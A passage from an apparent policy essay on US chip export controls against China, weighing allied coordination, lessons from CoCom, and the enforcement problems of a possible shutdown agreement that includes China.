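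Much of the remaining effect of export controls came from American leverage over foreign-made goods, but using that leverage weakens it by giving companies a reason to replace American technology. Lind and Mastanduno cite the satellite industry, where American firms' share of the world market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005 as strict export rules encouraged foreign manufacturers to design satellites without American parts. Other factors may have contributed to that fall.

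Lost revenue puts more strain on this coalition than it did on CoCom. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The chairman of SK Hynix said his company would not recover from giving up the Chinese market. China can also punish governments that cooperate with Washington, for instance by withholding minerals their industries need. The allies also disagree about the danger. Japan has a territorial dispute with China, whereas the Netherlands faces no direct threat from it and would give up sales mainly to protect others.

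Some experts want a formal successor to CoCom, in which members would adopt the same controls at the same time. This would have closed the nine-to-eleven-month gap in 2023. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it because a formal body would force governments to choose openly between the United States and China, and some might refuse to join. South Korea currently limits its exports without having to announce a policy against its largest customer. A shutdown order could avoid this problem if China were a member, because joining would not mean taking sides.

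A shutdown agreement would still face the problem of a leader that changes its mind. When Toshiba broke the rules, Washington could threaten it with the loss of the American market, but no ally could make a comparable threat when Washington itself resumed sales of the H20. The Netherlands and Japan could have loosened their own controls in response, but this would have helped China and exposed their companies to American penalties. Smaller members of a shutdown agreement would have the same trouble holding the United States to its word, and only China would have enough leverage to try.
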